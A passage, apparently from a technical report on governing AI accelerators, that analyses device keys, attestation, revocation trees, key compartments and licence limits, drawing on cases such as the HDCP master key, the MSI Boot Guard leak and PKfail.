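With that secret, an attacker could decrypt the traffic between any two devices and create keys for devices that never existed. HDCP had a revocation list to exclude stolen keys, but it was useless against someone who could make a new identity at any time. Certificates would have stopped attackers from inventing new devices, but not from impersonating existing ones or decrypting their traffic.

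In September 2010 someone posted the master key on the website Pastebin. An Intel spokesman said the company could use it to generate working device keys, as CBS News reported in *Intel*. News reports described the key as leaked, but the speaker in *The master key* (2024), a talk at the hacker conference 38C3, said their group had derived it from public sources and inexpensive hardware. If so, the attack that Crosby and colleagues described in 2001, or something close to it, worked in practice, and the authority's own security was irrelevant.

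HDCP's designers invented their own method because they wanted it to fit in fewer than 10,000 logic gates. That reason no longer holds, since Petrie cites a circuit for elliptic-curve signatures that uses under 9,000 gates. A standard KDF also avoids the weakness, because its output is not a simple sum of parts of the master key. Having the keys of a million chips would bring an attacker no closer to the master key than having one.

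### When one stolen identity can stand for thousands

A stolen device key should let the thief impersonate only one chip, but this limit depends on the verifier. Many verifiers check only that a genuine chip signed the report, and any working device key from the same maker passes that check.

Suppose a company has permission to keep 10,000 accelerators in Malaysia but has secretly sent them elsewhere. It extracts the key from one chip and copies it to a cheap computer in the Malaysian data centre. The verifier sends 10,000 requests, each with a different nonce, and the computer signs a valid reply to each one quickly enough to pass the location check. If the verifier counts valid replies without checking which chips they came from, it concludes that all the accelerators are in Malaysia.

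In autumn 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment could obtain its attestation keys and forge reports that passed at Intel's highest trust level. The attacker could also run GPU work outside the protected environment while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

The post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how blockchain networks reacted. Some had let any computer join if it could produce a valid report from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor. Every network that published a response either already had further controls on who could join or added them.

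### Checking for a particular chip

A regulator can limit the damage by keeping a register of chips and their public keys. The verifier then addresses each request to a particular chip and accepts only a reply signed with that chip's registered key. In the Malaysian example, one stolen key would account for only one accelerator, and the company would have to extract 9,999 more. At an hour per key, that would take one technician about five years. A well-funded smuggler could hire ten people and finish in six months, so the register makes the fraud much more expensive but not impossible.

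NVIDIA's attestation software already provides the information for such a check. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the software reports separate results for the certificate chain, the signature and the nonce, along with a unique identifier for the GPU and an overall result of true or false. An overall result of true means only that the GPU is genuine and that its software matches the reference values. To find out whether it is the expected GPU, a programmer also has to compare the identifier with a register.

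Some products deliberately leave out this information. An Android phone can certify that a key is in its secure hardware, but by default it does so with a factory key that many phones share or with a key it receives later over the network. *Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture* (2026) points out that the certificate does not identify the phone. This protects people from being tracked across apps. A data-centre accelerator needs this privacy much less, and governing it depends on telling one chip from another.

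The register also lets the verifier look for duplicates. If a thief copies a lawful chip's key and both copies remain in use, the verifier may receive a reply from Singapore at noon and another under the same identity from Frankfurt ten minutes later. Both signatures are valid, so the verifier can't tell from them which reply is false, but it can suspend the identity and send someone to inspect the chip. NVIDIA's software has a suitable warning for this, which appears when a certificate is on hold.

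Looking for duplicate identities is unlikely to catch an owner who cheats with their own chips. The owner can move the chip abroad, keep it from contacting any verifier, and leave only the impostor to answer. The regulator then sees one identity in the right place and has no second reply to compare it with. Catching this requires an inspection to check that a real accelerator is sending the replies.

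The register is only as reliable as its first entry for each chip, and that entry is hard to check if it was made after the processor left the factory. A project called Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm that particular processors are under a named provider's control. The Ritual engineer says this does not scale because someone has to verify every processor. Intel plans to let operators sign statements that they control specific processors, but the tools were not yet available when the post appeared.

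In Intel's scheme, a factory reset also allows recovery from a stolen identity, because it gives the processor a new identifier and invalidates the old statements. A regulator would have to handle resets carefully, because if the register automatically accepted the new identifier, an owner under suspicion could reset the chip to get a clean record.

The owner's physical access to the chip is the main reason to expect device keys to be stolen. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes a way to audit software without revealing it, responds to the 2025 attacks by recommending that a neutral third party host the hardware. Large cloud companies are natural candidates because neither side of the audit can easily enter their data centres. The same reasoning suggests that device keys are safer in chips rented from a major cloud company than in chips the customer owns, unless the cloud company itself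 wants to cheat.

A cheat can also use a genuine machine's identity without stealing its key. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a paper on proving which data centre a program is running in, treats this as the central threat. The attacker runs the program on their own machine and forwards requests for proof of identity to a genuine machine in the cloud, which correctly identifies itself. A regulator who wanted proof that a training run took place on registered accelerators would face the same problem. The chip's report would need to be tied to the training run as well as to the chip, because checking a register would confirm only which chip produced the report.

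### Excluding stolen device keys with a key tree

Once a verifier knows that someone has stolen a device key, it can delete that device's identity from the register. Excluding a chip is harder when an authorizer sends the same message to every chip. Suppose a regulator publishes a monthly file containing a secret value that chips need to keep working, and owners of offline chips copy the file to them by hand. The regulator wants every lawful chip to be able to decrypt the value, but not the chips whose keys it knows have been stolen.

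Encrypting the value separately for each lawful chip would work, but a million chips would need a million encrypted copies. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) describes two methods that produce a much shorter file. Both are for "stateless" devices, which have only the current file and the keys they received at the factory. A chip that has been in a warehouse for three years can therefore use the latest file without having received any of the earlier ones.

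The simpler method is called complete subtree. The regulator arranges the chips as the leaves of a binary tree and gives every point in the tree a random key. With eight chips, the tree looks like this:

```
                 A
         B               C
     D       E       F       G
   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8
```

Each chip holds the keys on the path from its own leaf to the top (Panario, *Analysis of Revocation Schemes*). Chip 3, for example, has its own key and the keys for nodes E, B and A. If no chip is excluded, the regulator encrypts the monthly value once with key A, which every chip has.

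To exclude chip 3, the regulator has to avoid the four keys that chip 3 holds. It encrypts the value separately with key D for chips 1 and 2, chip 4's own key, and key C for chips 5 to 8. All seven lawful chips can decrypt one of these three encrypted copies, but chip 3's keys can't decrypt any of the copies.

A tree for 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) chips has 20 steps from leaf to top, so each chip stores 21 keys. Excluding one chip takes 20 parts. Excluding many chips takes fewer parts per chip, because the chips share some branches. Excluding r of N chips takes at most about r × log<sub>2</sub>(N/r) parts, or roughly 10,000 parts to exclude 1,000 chips from this tree.

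The second method, subset difference, shortens the message by giving the chips more keys. Each group consists of every chip below one point in the tree except those below a second, lower point. In the small tree, the regulator can exclude chip 3 with a one-part message, encrypted with the key for "everyone under A except chip 3".

There are too many such groups for a chip to store a key for each, so it calculates the keys instead. The regulator gives each point in the tree a random starting value. A one-way function turns that value into two more, one for each branch below, and is applied again to each new value down the tree. The value derived for a lower point is used to produce the key for the group that excludes that point.

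Each chip receives the values for the branches next to its own path. From these it can calculate the key for any group it belongs to. It can't calculate the key for a group that excludes it, because that would mean running the function backwards.

In the small tree, chip 3 needs three values for groups that start at A, two for B and one for E. With 20 steps, a chip needs 20 + 19 + ... + 1 = 210 values, plus one key for months when no chip is excluded, for a total of 211. A message that excludes r chips needs at most 2r − 1 parts, or 1,999 for 1,000 exclusions. Naor and colleagues put the average at about 1.38r, or about 1,380 parts.

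| Method | Keys stored in each chip | Parts needed to exclude 1,000 chips | Size of the message at 32 bytes a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy for each lawful chip | 1 | 1,047,576 | 34 MB |
| Complete subtree | 21 | About 10,000 | 0.32 MB |
| Subset difference | 211 | At most 1,999 | 0.06 MB |

The copy-protection system AACS uses subset difference for Blu-ray and HD DVD discs. The specification from AACS LA (2019), the body that licenses the system, describes a Media Key Block that comes with the protected content. A player with valid keys uses the block to calculate the media key, which it needs to obtain the keys for the film. An excluded player can't calculate the media key for new discs, but it can still play discs made before its exclusion because their blocks can't change. Similarly, an excluded AI chip could still use any monthly value it had already received.

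A key tree does not authenticate the sender of a message. Every chip holds key A, so a thief who extracts the keys from any one chip can encrypt a message that all the others will decrypt. The thief could also take the current monthly value from a chip that is not excluded and encrypt it for the excluded ones. To prevent this, chips must check a signature on the whole message before using it, as AACS requires of its devices. Every device accepts the governance key that makes this signature, and the tree does not limit the damage if that key is compromised. The regulator's store of tree keys is equally critical, because a thief who copies it can decrypt every future message regardless of the exclusions.

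The regulator also has to know which keys to exclude. If inspectors seize a machine that decrypts the monthly file with stolen keys, they can find out which chips' keys it has by sending it test messages that only some chips can read. In the simplest case, each test halves the number of possible chips, so 20 tests identify one chip among a million. Naor and colleagues extended this to machines that combine keys from several devices, without assuming a maximum number of stolen keys.

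Most AI chips would not need a tree, because a regulator that issues a separate licence for each chip can exclude one by not sending it another licence, and even 34 megabytes is a trivial download for a data centre. Trees were designed for discs, which reach millions of players as identical copies. They would suit AI governance only if regulators had to send the same file to every chip, for example because owners refused to reveal which chips they had.

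## Keys for a batch, a customer or a region

Giving every chip its own licence key could mean managing millions of keys, so many designs would let a group of chips share one. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends a different key for each batch. An authorizer could instead use one for each customer or region. The choice determines which owners share a key, and so who can benefit if it is stolen and whose chips stop working when the authorizer withdraws it.

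### How a chip gets its compartment

A chip's compartment for licences depends on which public key it uses to check them. The maker can hardwire that key, burn it into fuses, or let a signed message set it.

With a hardwired key, all chips printed from the same mask permanently share a compartment. The maker has to choose the compartments before it knows who will buy the chips, so hardwiring is useful for separating batches but little else.

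Fuses let the factory choose a chip's compartment after testing the chip, by burning in the hash of that compartment's public key. Neighbouring chips from one silicon wafer can therefore go to different customers with different keys. Someone who controls the computer that programs the fuses could burn in the hash of their own key, so the maker should read the hashes back on separate equipment before shipping.

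A signed assignment can move a chip to a new compartment after the chip's sale. The assignment contains the chip's device ID, the new compartment's public key and an assignment number. The chip checks the signature against a permanent public key from the factory, confirms that the number is higher than the last one, and stores the new compartment's key. Without the number, an owner could reload an old assignment and return the chip to a compartment with a stolen key. The chip needs memory that it can update but its owner can't. If that memory is made of fuses, each move uses up some of them, so the chip can move only a limited number of times.

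### The key that reassigns chips

Somebody has to sign these assignments, and every movable chip has to accept the signature. Suppose 4 million chips in 40 compartments all accept the same assignment key. Anyone who steals that key can assign smuggled chips to their own licence-signing key, without needing any of the 40 genuine licence-signing keys.

The designer could list the 40 permitted public keys in the chip's permanent memory, so that a chip can only be assigned to one of them. A thief with only the assignment key then couldn't unlock any chips. But a thief who also has one licence-signing key can move smuggled chips from the other 39 compartments into the compartment that key controls, so stealing two keys is enough to expose every chip.

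Moving a chip between compartments is safer if each move requires two signatures, one from the assignment key and one from a release key that belongs to the chip's current compartment. A thief with the assignment key and one release key can then take over the chips in that release key's compartment but no others. However, if the authorizer loses every copy of a release key, the chips in that key's compartment can never leave it.

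Both keys can stay offline even if chips change hands often, because the keyholders can approve many moves at once. If 5% of the 4 million chips moved each year, the keyholders would have about 550 moves a day to approve, but they could sign one list a week that covers several thousand chips.

An intruder can also use reassignment for sabotage, halting lawful chips by moving them to a compartment where their owners can't get licences. As with licences, someone with the firmware-signing key can bypass all these rules unless fixed circuits enforce them.

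### Batches, customers or regions

Batches are the simplest compartments. A chip's batch never changes, so the maker can fix it at the factory, and there is no assignment key to steal. But batches don't follow legal boundaries. A stolen key might cover chips owned by a French university, a cloud company in Texas and a smuggler. If the authorizer withdraws the key, the university and the cloud company lose their licences over a problem they had nothing to do with. Several governments may have to agree on what to do.

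How the factory distributes each batch also affects the damage a stolen key can do. A company that orders 100,000 chips may get nearly all of them from one batch, so a single key can unlock or halt nearly the whole cluster. If each order draws evenly on all 40 compartments, one stolen key affects only 2,500 of those chips, which makes it much less useful to a smuggler who wants a large cluster. But mixing also makes sabotage more widespread, because every data centre then has some chips that accept the stolen key, and losing 2.5% of the chips in a cluster could interrupt a training run that uses all of them. An authorizer should therefore mix the batches if it worries mainly about smuggling, and keep each customer's chips together if it worries mainly about sabotage.

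When each customer has its own key, keys correspond to contracts, so the authorizer can set terms for one company, run a separate licence server for it, and replace its key without affecting other customers. This works well when the customer is a victim of the theft.

The customer may also be the adversary. If it plans to use its chips for forbidden work, it has to steal only one key, which works on every chip it bought. Customer compartments can also concentrate smuggled chips. In the earlier example of 200,000 smuggled chips spread evenly over 40 compartments, each key unlocked 5,000. If the same chips came from four dishonest resellers with one compartment each, a single key would unlock 50,000. The customer named in the contract is often not the user, since cloud companies rent their chips to others.

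Regional keys match jurisdictions, so a European regulator could license chips in Europe with a key that American officials cannot use. This might make governments more willing to accept chips that stop working without a licence. However, a chip cannot reliably determine its location, so one assigned to Europe still accepts the European key after someone smuggles it to another continent. The authorizer can check a chip's location before signing each licence, but a thief who signs licences with a stolen key will skip that check.

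Smugglers can also choose which region to buy from. If one regulator guards its key badly, they can steal that key and look for second-hand chips assigned to that region. The risk of forbidden use therefore depends heavily on the worst-protected key.

### A chip resold from Germany to Japan

Suppose a German cloud company sells a used accelerator to a company in Japan. The chip accepts licences signed with the European key and has to end up accepting only the Japanese one. In a scheme with release keys, an honest sale could go like this:

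1. The seller gives the European authorizer the chip's device ID and the buyer's name. The authorizer checks that nobody has reported the chip stolen and that the seller has any export licence it needs.
2. The European authorizer stops issuing licences for the chip.
3. The holders of the assignment key and the European release key sign a message that contains the device ID, the Japanese public keys and assignment number 2.
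4. The seller loads this message while the chip is still in Germany. The chip verifies both signatures, confirms that its last assignment number was 1, replaces the European keys with the Japanese ones and cancels any remaining allowance.
5. The chip signs a report of its new assignment, including a fresh nonce from the European authorizer. Only then do the two authorizers change its entry in their registers.
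6. The seller ships the chip, which cannot compute on the way because it has no licence.
7. In Japan, a nearby landmark times the chip's reply to a request. If the result fits the buyer's address, the Japanese authorizer issues the first licence.

The order of these steps matters. If the buyer loaded the message after delivery, the chip would accept European licences throughout the journey, and a dishonest buyer might never load it. If the authorizers updated their registers without waiting for the report in step 5, they might list a chip as Japanese while someone with a stolen European key was still running it.

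A smuggler would move the chip without following the procedure. If the European authorizer checks locations before renewing eight-day licences, it will soon stop renewing the chip's licence, and the chip will halt. Someone could then restart it anywhere with a stolen European key, but not with a stolen Japanese one.

### Boot Guard keys leaked from MSI, 2023

PC makers already have separate keys, and several leaks have tested this separation. In Intel Boot Guard, a secure-boot system for PCs, the factory burns the hash of the PC maker's root public key into fuses in the chipset. That key authenticates a second key, which signs a file containing the hash of the first firmware to run.

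A leak in 2022 exposed keys for Lenovo computers. In April 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message attacked the PC maker MSI and released 1.5 terabytes of its data, including private keys. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) counted the affected products.

| Leak | Private keys | Products affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lenovo, 2022 | 5 Boot Guard keys and 1 for sensor firmware | 47, from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel |
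| MSI, 2023 | 4 Boot Guard keys | 116, from MSI |
| MSI, 2023 | 27 keys for signing firmware images | 57, from MSI |
| MSI, 2023 | 1 Intel key for PC makers | 14, from several makers |

MSI had a separate image-signing key for about every two products, but this did little to limit the damage because the attackers got all 27 keys in the same breach. Restricting keys to one company worked better, since the four Boot Guard keys affected only MSI's products. The number of affected products is uncertain, as Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) had put it at 166.

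In other cases, manufacturers shared keys that were supposed to be separate. Binarly, a firmware security company, found Intel and Supermicro devices that used the same leaked Boot Guard key, and suspected that Intel was generating keys for PC makers instead of letting them create their own. In 2025 Binarly also found two Boot Guard private keys in an update package for Clevo computers, and then found 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices that used the same two keys.

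The effects of these leaks have lasted because a hash in the fuses is hard to change. Matrosov and Pagani found firmware released in 2025 that still relied on keys from the earlier leaks.

### PKfail, 2024

PCs have a second check, called Secure Boot, which controls what software may start the operating system. Its top key is the Platform Key, and whoever has the private half can add other keys and so approve any software. Each manufacturer is supposed to create its own Platform Key.

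American Megatrends International (AMI) writes basic firmware that many manufacturers adapt. It included sample Platform Keys for testing, labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and expected manufacturers to replace them, but many didn't. Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) reported 22 test keys across almost 850 kinds of device, and in more than 10% of the firmware images examined.

An apparent employee of a hardware manufacturer had published one of the private keys on the code-sharing site GitHub, in a file protected by a four-character password. It stayed there for at least four months. Binarly's data link the key to 364 products, including gaming laptops and server motherboards, from seven makers: Acer, Dell, Fujitsu, Gigabyte, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro.

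A buyer would have assumed that Dell and Fujitsu computers were in different compartments. Normal use didn't reveal the shared key, because it works just as well as separate keys. Researchers had publicly reported the problem in 2016, yet manufacturers were still releasing affected firmware in June 2024. Binarly (2024) later invited people to submit firmware for testing and found an untrusted key in 791 of 10,095 images, about 8%. Affected devices included medical equipment, cash machines and voting machines.

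Having many keys did not prevent this. According to Matrosov and Pagani, Lenovo used 154 Platform Keys between 2021 and 2024 and Acer used only 6, but both companies had products with the leaked test key. To find such mistakes, inspectors have to compare the keys themselves. For AI chips, a regulator could read the public-key hash from a few chips in each compartment and check that no two compartments share a key and that none uses a test key. The hashes are not secret, so reading them would not create a new risk.

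PKfail is easier to repair than the Boot Guard leaks, because PCs store the Platform Key in memory that software can update. CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software flaws, hosts a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the test keys. A chip with a changeable assignment would also be easier to repair, if its owner wanted the repair.

### Why 100,000 devices share a key

FIDO, a set of standards for logging in to websites with a phone or small security device instead of a password, deliberately uses large batches. A FIDO device can have an attestation key, which proves to a website that the device is a genuine product of a certain model. If each device had its own key, websites could compare certificates and recognise the same person across sites. At least 100,000 devices therefore share each key.

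*Attestation privacy advice creates large scale security risks* (Ackermann, 2019) explained why the batches should not be much larger. If a manufacturer put one key in ten million devices and someone extracted it from any of them, all ten million would lose their trusted status. If each key covered 100,000 devices, the same theft would affect 1% of them. Phone makers followed a similar rule. The compatibility requirements for Android 14 suggested using one attestation key for up to 100,000 units of a product, and allowed a different key for each further 100,000.

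A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* describes what happens when a batch key leaks. A keybox is a file of attestation keys and certificates that the manufacturer loads into a phone. Some manufacturers failed to protect these keys, and people copied them to modified phones, which then passed as genuine. If Google revokes a leaked key, honest owners' phones in the same batch also fail the checks, but if it doesn't, the modified phones keep passing. People trade working keyboxes online, and community reports suggest that Google often revokes them within days or a couple of weeks.

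A-SIT Plus considers leaked keys most useful to people who control the device themselves, and poorly suited to criminals who spread malware to strangers. A chip smuggler controls the device and has good reason to make it look genuine.

Honest owners may have no way to recover from a compromised key. W3C's *Web Authentication*, the web standard that uses FIDO devices, notes that a manufacturer may need to install new private keys through a firmware update. If the manufacturer can't do this, websites may never be able to trust further attestations from the affected devices.

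This problem arose with YubiKeys, a popular brand of security device. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) disclosed that someone with an older model and specialised equipment could extract its private keys, including the attestation key, and use the attestation key to make a fake YubiKey that passed as genuine. YubiKeys from the same production batch share an attestation certificate, so one extraction could discredit the whole batch. Yubico does not allow firmware updates, because they could introduce new flaws, and it offered no replacement programme. It rated the problem as moderate and suggested that organisations relying on attestation add another kind of credential.

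A batch of 100,000 AI chips is far too large to share a key, because one compromised key could allow forbidden use of enough accelerators for a very large training cluster. The same number of phones is a tiny part of the phone market.

### Android replaces batch keys

Google has since found a way to give each phone its own identity without letting apps track it. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, describes the method, called remote key provisioning:

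1. Each phone generates a permanent key pair. The factory sends the public key to Google, and the private key never leaves the phone's secure hardware.
2. When the phone goes online, it generates new attestation keys and signs a request for certificates with its permanent key.
3. Google's servers check the request against the factory's list and certify the new keys.
4. The phone uses a different attestation key for each app, and requests more before the certificates expire.

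In 2022 these certificates generally lasted up to two months. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) says the keys now change every 14 days. If someone compromises a phone, Google can stop certifying its keys without affecting other phones of that model. Factories also no longer handle secret attestation keys, which Google used to send them. The rules for Android 17 drop the figure of 100,000 and require only that attestation keys not serve as permanent identifiers.

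The change took years. Bires expected Android 13 to make the method mandatory, but A-SIT Plus says the requirement began with Android 15, and many older phones still have batch keys. The key that certifies attestation keys must also always be online, which makes it a valuable and exposed target.

### Privacy and small compartments

The smaller a compartment is, the more it reveals about its members. If 500 chips share a key and one company owns them all, anyone who sees the certificate can recognise that company's chips. Privacy matters less for accelerators than for phones, but a cloud company may not want its tenants or competitors to learn how many chips it has in each country, and a government may object if a foreign verifier can follow each chip across its territory. Neutral labels such as "compartment 27" help a little, because only the authorizer knows which customer each label refers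 to, but anyone who saw enough of these certificates could probably work it out.

Remote provisioning resolves much of this conflict by dividing the information between two parties. In Android's version, the server that checks a phone's permanent key doesn't see the new attestation keys, so Google can't link them to the phone, according to Bires. But Google runs all of these servers, so users have to trust it to keep them separate. W3C's *FIDO Key Attestation* describes an older arrangement, called a Privacy CA, in which a trusted third party sees the device's permanent key and certifies the temporary ones.

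A regulator could adopt the same arrangement for AI chips. It would see each chip's permanent identity, while tenants and other outsiders would see only a temporary certificate showing that the chip is genuine and in a region such as Europe. If the regulator checked the chip's location at each renewal, a chip that moved would have a certificate for its old region for at most 14 days. Updating the region this way would be much easier than reassigning the chip, but it works only for attestation.

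Temporary keys also make it harder to count chips. A verifier that sees 10,000 different temporary certificates cannot tell whether they belong to 10,000 chips or to one chip that requested 10,000 keys. The regulator would have to limit how many current certificates each chip can have, or tell the verifier how many chips there are.

### Several certificate owners on one device

A device can belong to more than one compartment at once for attestation. NVIDIA's ConnectX-9, a network adapter for data centres, has slots for customers' own certificate chains, as BlueField-3 does. The Open Compute Project's draft specification would let a data-centre operator and the tenant who leases a device each certify it, and a verifier would request the certificate it trusts. Someone who stole the tenant's root key could deceive the tenant's verifiers, but not the operator's.

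The operator needs the manufacturer's certificate only when it enrols a new device. If someone later steals the manufacturer's keys, the operator can keep trusting the devices it has already certified, though it would need another way to check new ones.

When the operator sells the device, both the operator and the tenant should revoke their certificates. Changing the firmware disables the tenant's certificate only until somebody restores the old version. The draft does not specify how to revoke certificates.

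These slots only help a chip prove its identity. They don't affect whose licences or firmware it accepts, so a regulator with its own slot would still need a licence-signing key that the chip recognises.

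## Authorizations limited by chip, amount and time

Compartments limit how many chips accept a stolen licence-signing key. Licences can also carry limits, such as a device ID, an allowance or an expiry date, but how much these help depends on what the attacker has gained. Someone who copies a licence file has one signed message that they can't change. An intruder on the licence server can make the HSM sign new licences until someone shuts them out, but can't extract the key. Someone who copies the signing key can sign licences anywhere, and no server records them.

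Someone who has copied the key can choose the limits in a licence, so the authorizer can only restrain them by limiting the key itself, for example through its certificate.

### What each limit stops

| Limit in the licence | Effect on a copied licence | Effect on an intruder in the signing service |
|---|---|---|
| Device ID | It works on only one chip | The intruder needs a separate signature for each chip |
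| Rising licence ID | It works only once | Almost none, because the intruder can request future IDs |
| Random nonce from the chip | It works only once, on the chip that made the request | The intruder can't sign for future requests |
| Allowance | It permits a fixed amount of computing | More signatures for the same amount, if the chip enforces a maximum |
| Workload | It permits only the named work | None, if the intruder can name the work |
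| Expiry date | It stops working on that date | None, if the intruder can choose the date |

Several of these effects depend on which computer fills in the licence. An HSM normally signs whatever it receives, so an intruder who controls the computer that prepares licences can enter any device ID, allowance or date. A separate device in front of the HSM could check each device ID against the register, reject large allowances and add the date from its own clock. The intruder would then have to break into that device too.

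Without such a check, the intruder can easily get around an expiry date. Even if chips reject any licence valid for more than a day, the intruder can request a separate one for each day until 2031, which together would cover the life of the chip.

The chip should also enforce a maximum allowance per signature, because otherwise a single signature could license it for years. If the maximum is one day, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> clock cycles at 1.5 billion a second, running one chip for five years takes about 1,826 signatures.

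An allowance can also limit something other than clock cycles. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) lists arithmetic operations, energy, memory traffic and the data that chips send one another, and notes that a chip could throttle one of these without limiting the others. A low limit on traffic between chips would hamper large training runs, which need constant communication, but leave each chip useful for smaller jobs. A stolen licence with that limit would be much less useful to a secret training project.

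Petrie's 2025 paper suggests, as future work, licences that also restrict the workload by permitting a chip to compute only with particular model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The chip would need a reliable way to recognise those weights, and the paper does not propose one. The 2024 design treats all work alike, which Petrie expected to make it simpler to build than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021.

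### Counters and nonces

The counter in Petrie's 2024 design and the random nonces in the 2025 design both stop owners from reusing licences, but what an intruder can do with a few hours of access to the signing service differs greatly between the two designs.

Suppose a smuggler has 5,000 chips that use counters, and wants a one-day licence for each chip for every day of the next five years. That takes about 9.1 million signatures. If the service can sign 1,000 licences a second, an intruder could collect them all in about two and a half hours. Shutting the intruder out afterwards would not affect the licences already signed.

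With random nonces, the smuggler has to switch on each chip, send its nonce to the intruder and load the authorization the intruder sends back. The supply of new authorizations ends when the intruder loses access.

Petrie's 2025 design still leaves a gap that the paper does not discuss. Each valid licence adds to the allowance stored in the chip, and the paper states no upper limit on the total. A smuggler could therefore keep requesting and loading licences. At one licence every ten seconds, a 48-hour intrusion would give each chip 17,280 one-day licences, or 47 years of computing. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, but a smuggler with a reliable power supply could keep it for a long time. Making each licence reset the allowance to one day, instead of adding a day, would close the gap.

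The nonce must also be unpredictable. For blocks without a random-number generator, Petrie proposes combining the block's ID with a stored counter. Each nonce is then different, which prevents reuse, but an intruder who knows the ID and the current count can predict every later nonce and sign authorizations for them in advance.

Random nonces have costs of their own:

| | Counter | Random nonce |
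|---|---|---|
| What the chip needs | Memory that keeps its value without power and can't go backwards | A reliable random-number generator |
| Messages | The owner loads a licence | The owner sends out a request, then loads a licence |
| Licences signed in advance | They work later | They fail |
| Restart while the authorizer is offline | The owner can load a spare licence | The chip has to wait |

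Existing chips may have little memory for the counter, and Petrie guesses that they have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each licence burned one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses could accept only 100 licences, so each would have to last about 18 days to cover five years. A new chip could include more, and the 2025 paper calculates that 2,000 antifuses would be enough for daily licences over the same period. But burning an antifuse requires a high voltage from outside the security block, which an attacker might cut off. The block should therefore confirm that the count has risen before it grants the allowance.

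Flash memory can hold a larger count, but frequent writing wears it out. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that an attacker may cut the power when the chip should be saving the new value.

Nonces need no such memory, and accidental repeats are not a practical concern. Even if the billion security blocks in Petrie's calculations each used two licences a day for five years, or about 3.65 trillion in total, the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches an earlier one would be about 1 in 10<sup>26</sup>. The larger difficulty is that each chip has to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, and operators of data centres with no internet connection may worry that someone could hide stolen data in those messages.

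### Licences that owners save up

An owner can misuse genuine licences by stockpiling them. If a company receives licences faster than it needs them, it can save the surplus and keep computing after the regulator stops issuing more. That would defeat an emergency halt, or let the company move its chips to a prohibited location and run them there for months.

Petrie proposes requiring attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before the regulator issues more. The chip's signed report would include the ID of the last licence it used. If the regulator allows one spare licence at a time and each licence lasts eight days, a chip could run for at most 16 days after receiving its last licence.

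The check that a chip has used its licences depends on the device key. An owner who has extracted that key can sign false reports of use and keep collecting new licences. A regulator could compare the reports with inspection results, but an inspector who finds a saved licence file can't tell how many copies exist elsewhere.

Random nonces largely prevent this kind of saving too, provided the chip has a maximum balance. An expiry date would also work if the chip had a trustworthy clock, which is one reason O'Gara and colleagues consider adding clocks to AI chips.

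### Intel On Demand

Intel has already sold processors that accept signed licences. Its On Demand programme let customers pay to switch on features built into some Xeon server processors. According to Intel (2022), each licence identifies one processor by its inventory number, has its own 64-bit ID and covers either a one-time upgrade or metered use. The owner first loads a certificate for the licence key, and the processor uses that key to check the licence.

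The processor records how many licences it has received, and this number only goes up. A meter counts how long the processor and each licensed feature have been in use. The processor can sign hashes of the licence and meter records, so a verifier can detect changes to them. Petrie's check against stockpiling needs this kind of evidence.

The licence format does not list an expiry date, which suits a customer who has bought a feature permanently but would not suit a regulator. The processor's licence memory permits a limited number of updates, and the processor reports when 50%, 75% and 90% of them have been used. Daily licences would need memory that allows more updates, or a design that does not write to memory for each licence.

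TechSpot reports that the programme has effectively ended and that Intel archived its public code repository on 10 November 2025. Many people had objected to paying extra for functions in hardware that customers already owned. A regulator's licences could meet similar resistance, since they would also restrict chips that customers had paid for.

### Permissions that can only become narrower

Sometimes an authorizer wants another organisation to issue licences within limits. A regulator might let a cloud company divide an allowance among its own 10,000 chips but not license anyone else's.

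Google researchers and colleagues at two universities designed a credential for this kind of sharing between online services. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, use an HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the code to the key. Applied to licences, the chain of codes might look like this:

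T<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(K, licence number)

T<sub>2</sub> = HMAC(T<sub>1</sub>, "only chips 1 to 10,000")

T<sub>3</sub> = HMAC(T<sub>2</sub>, "only chip 4,711, for one day")

The regulator holds the secret key K and gives the company T<sub>2</sub> with the text of the first restriction. The company can calculate T<sub>3</sub> and send it to a data centre with the text of the restrictions. An intruder there can add restrictions but can't remove any, because that would require T<sub>2</sub> or T<sub>1</sub>. Whoever checks the credential starts from K, recalculates the chain and enforces every restriction in it.

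An AI chip needs K to check the credential, which is a drawback. If every chip held the same K, someone who extracted it from one chip could forge credentials for all of them. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, and they outline a public-key version without this disadvantage.

Certificates can limit licences in the same way. The root could certify a licence-signing key only for chips 1 to 100,000 and for at most one day's computing per licence. If the chip checks each licence against these limits, they still apply to someone who has copied the key, because the thief can't alter the certificate, whatever numbers they write in the licence.

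### Signing keys that expire

A certificate can also limit how long a stolen key works. The root, or an offline intermediate below it, could certify a new licence-signing key every week. A thief who copied the key would then have to steal another the following week, even if nobody had noticed the first theft.

Website certificates are also moving to shorter lifetimes. *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025) set out a proposal to the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules. The maximum lifetime was then 398 days. According to DigiCert, a certificate authority, it fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 under the approved schedule and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

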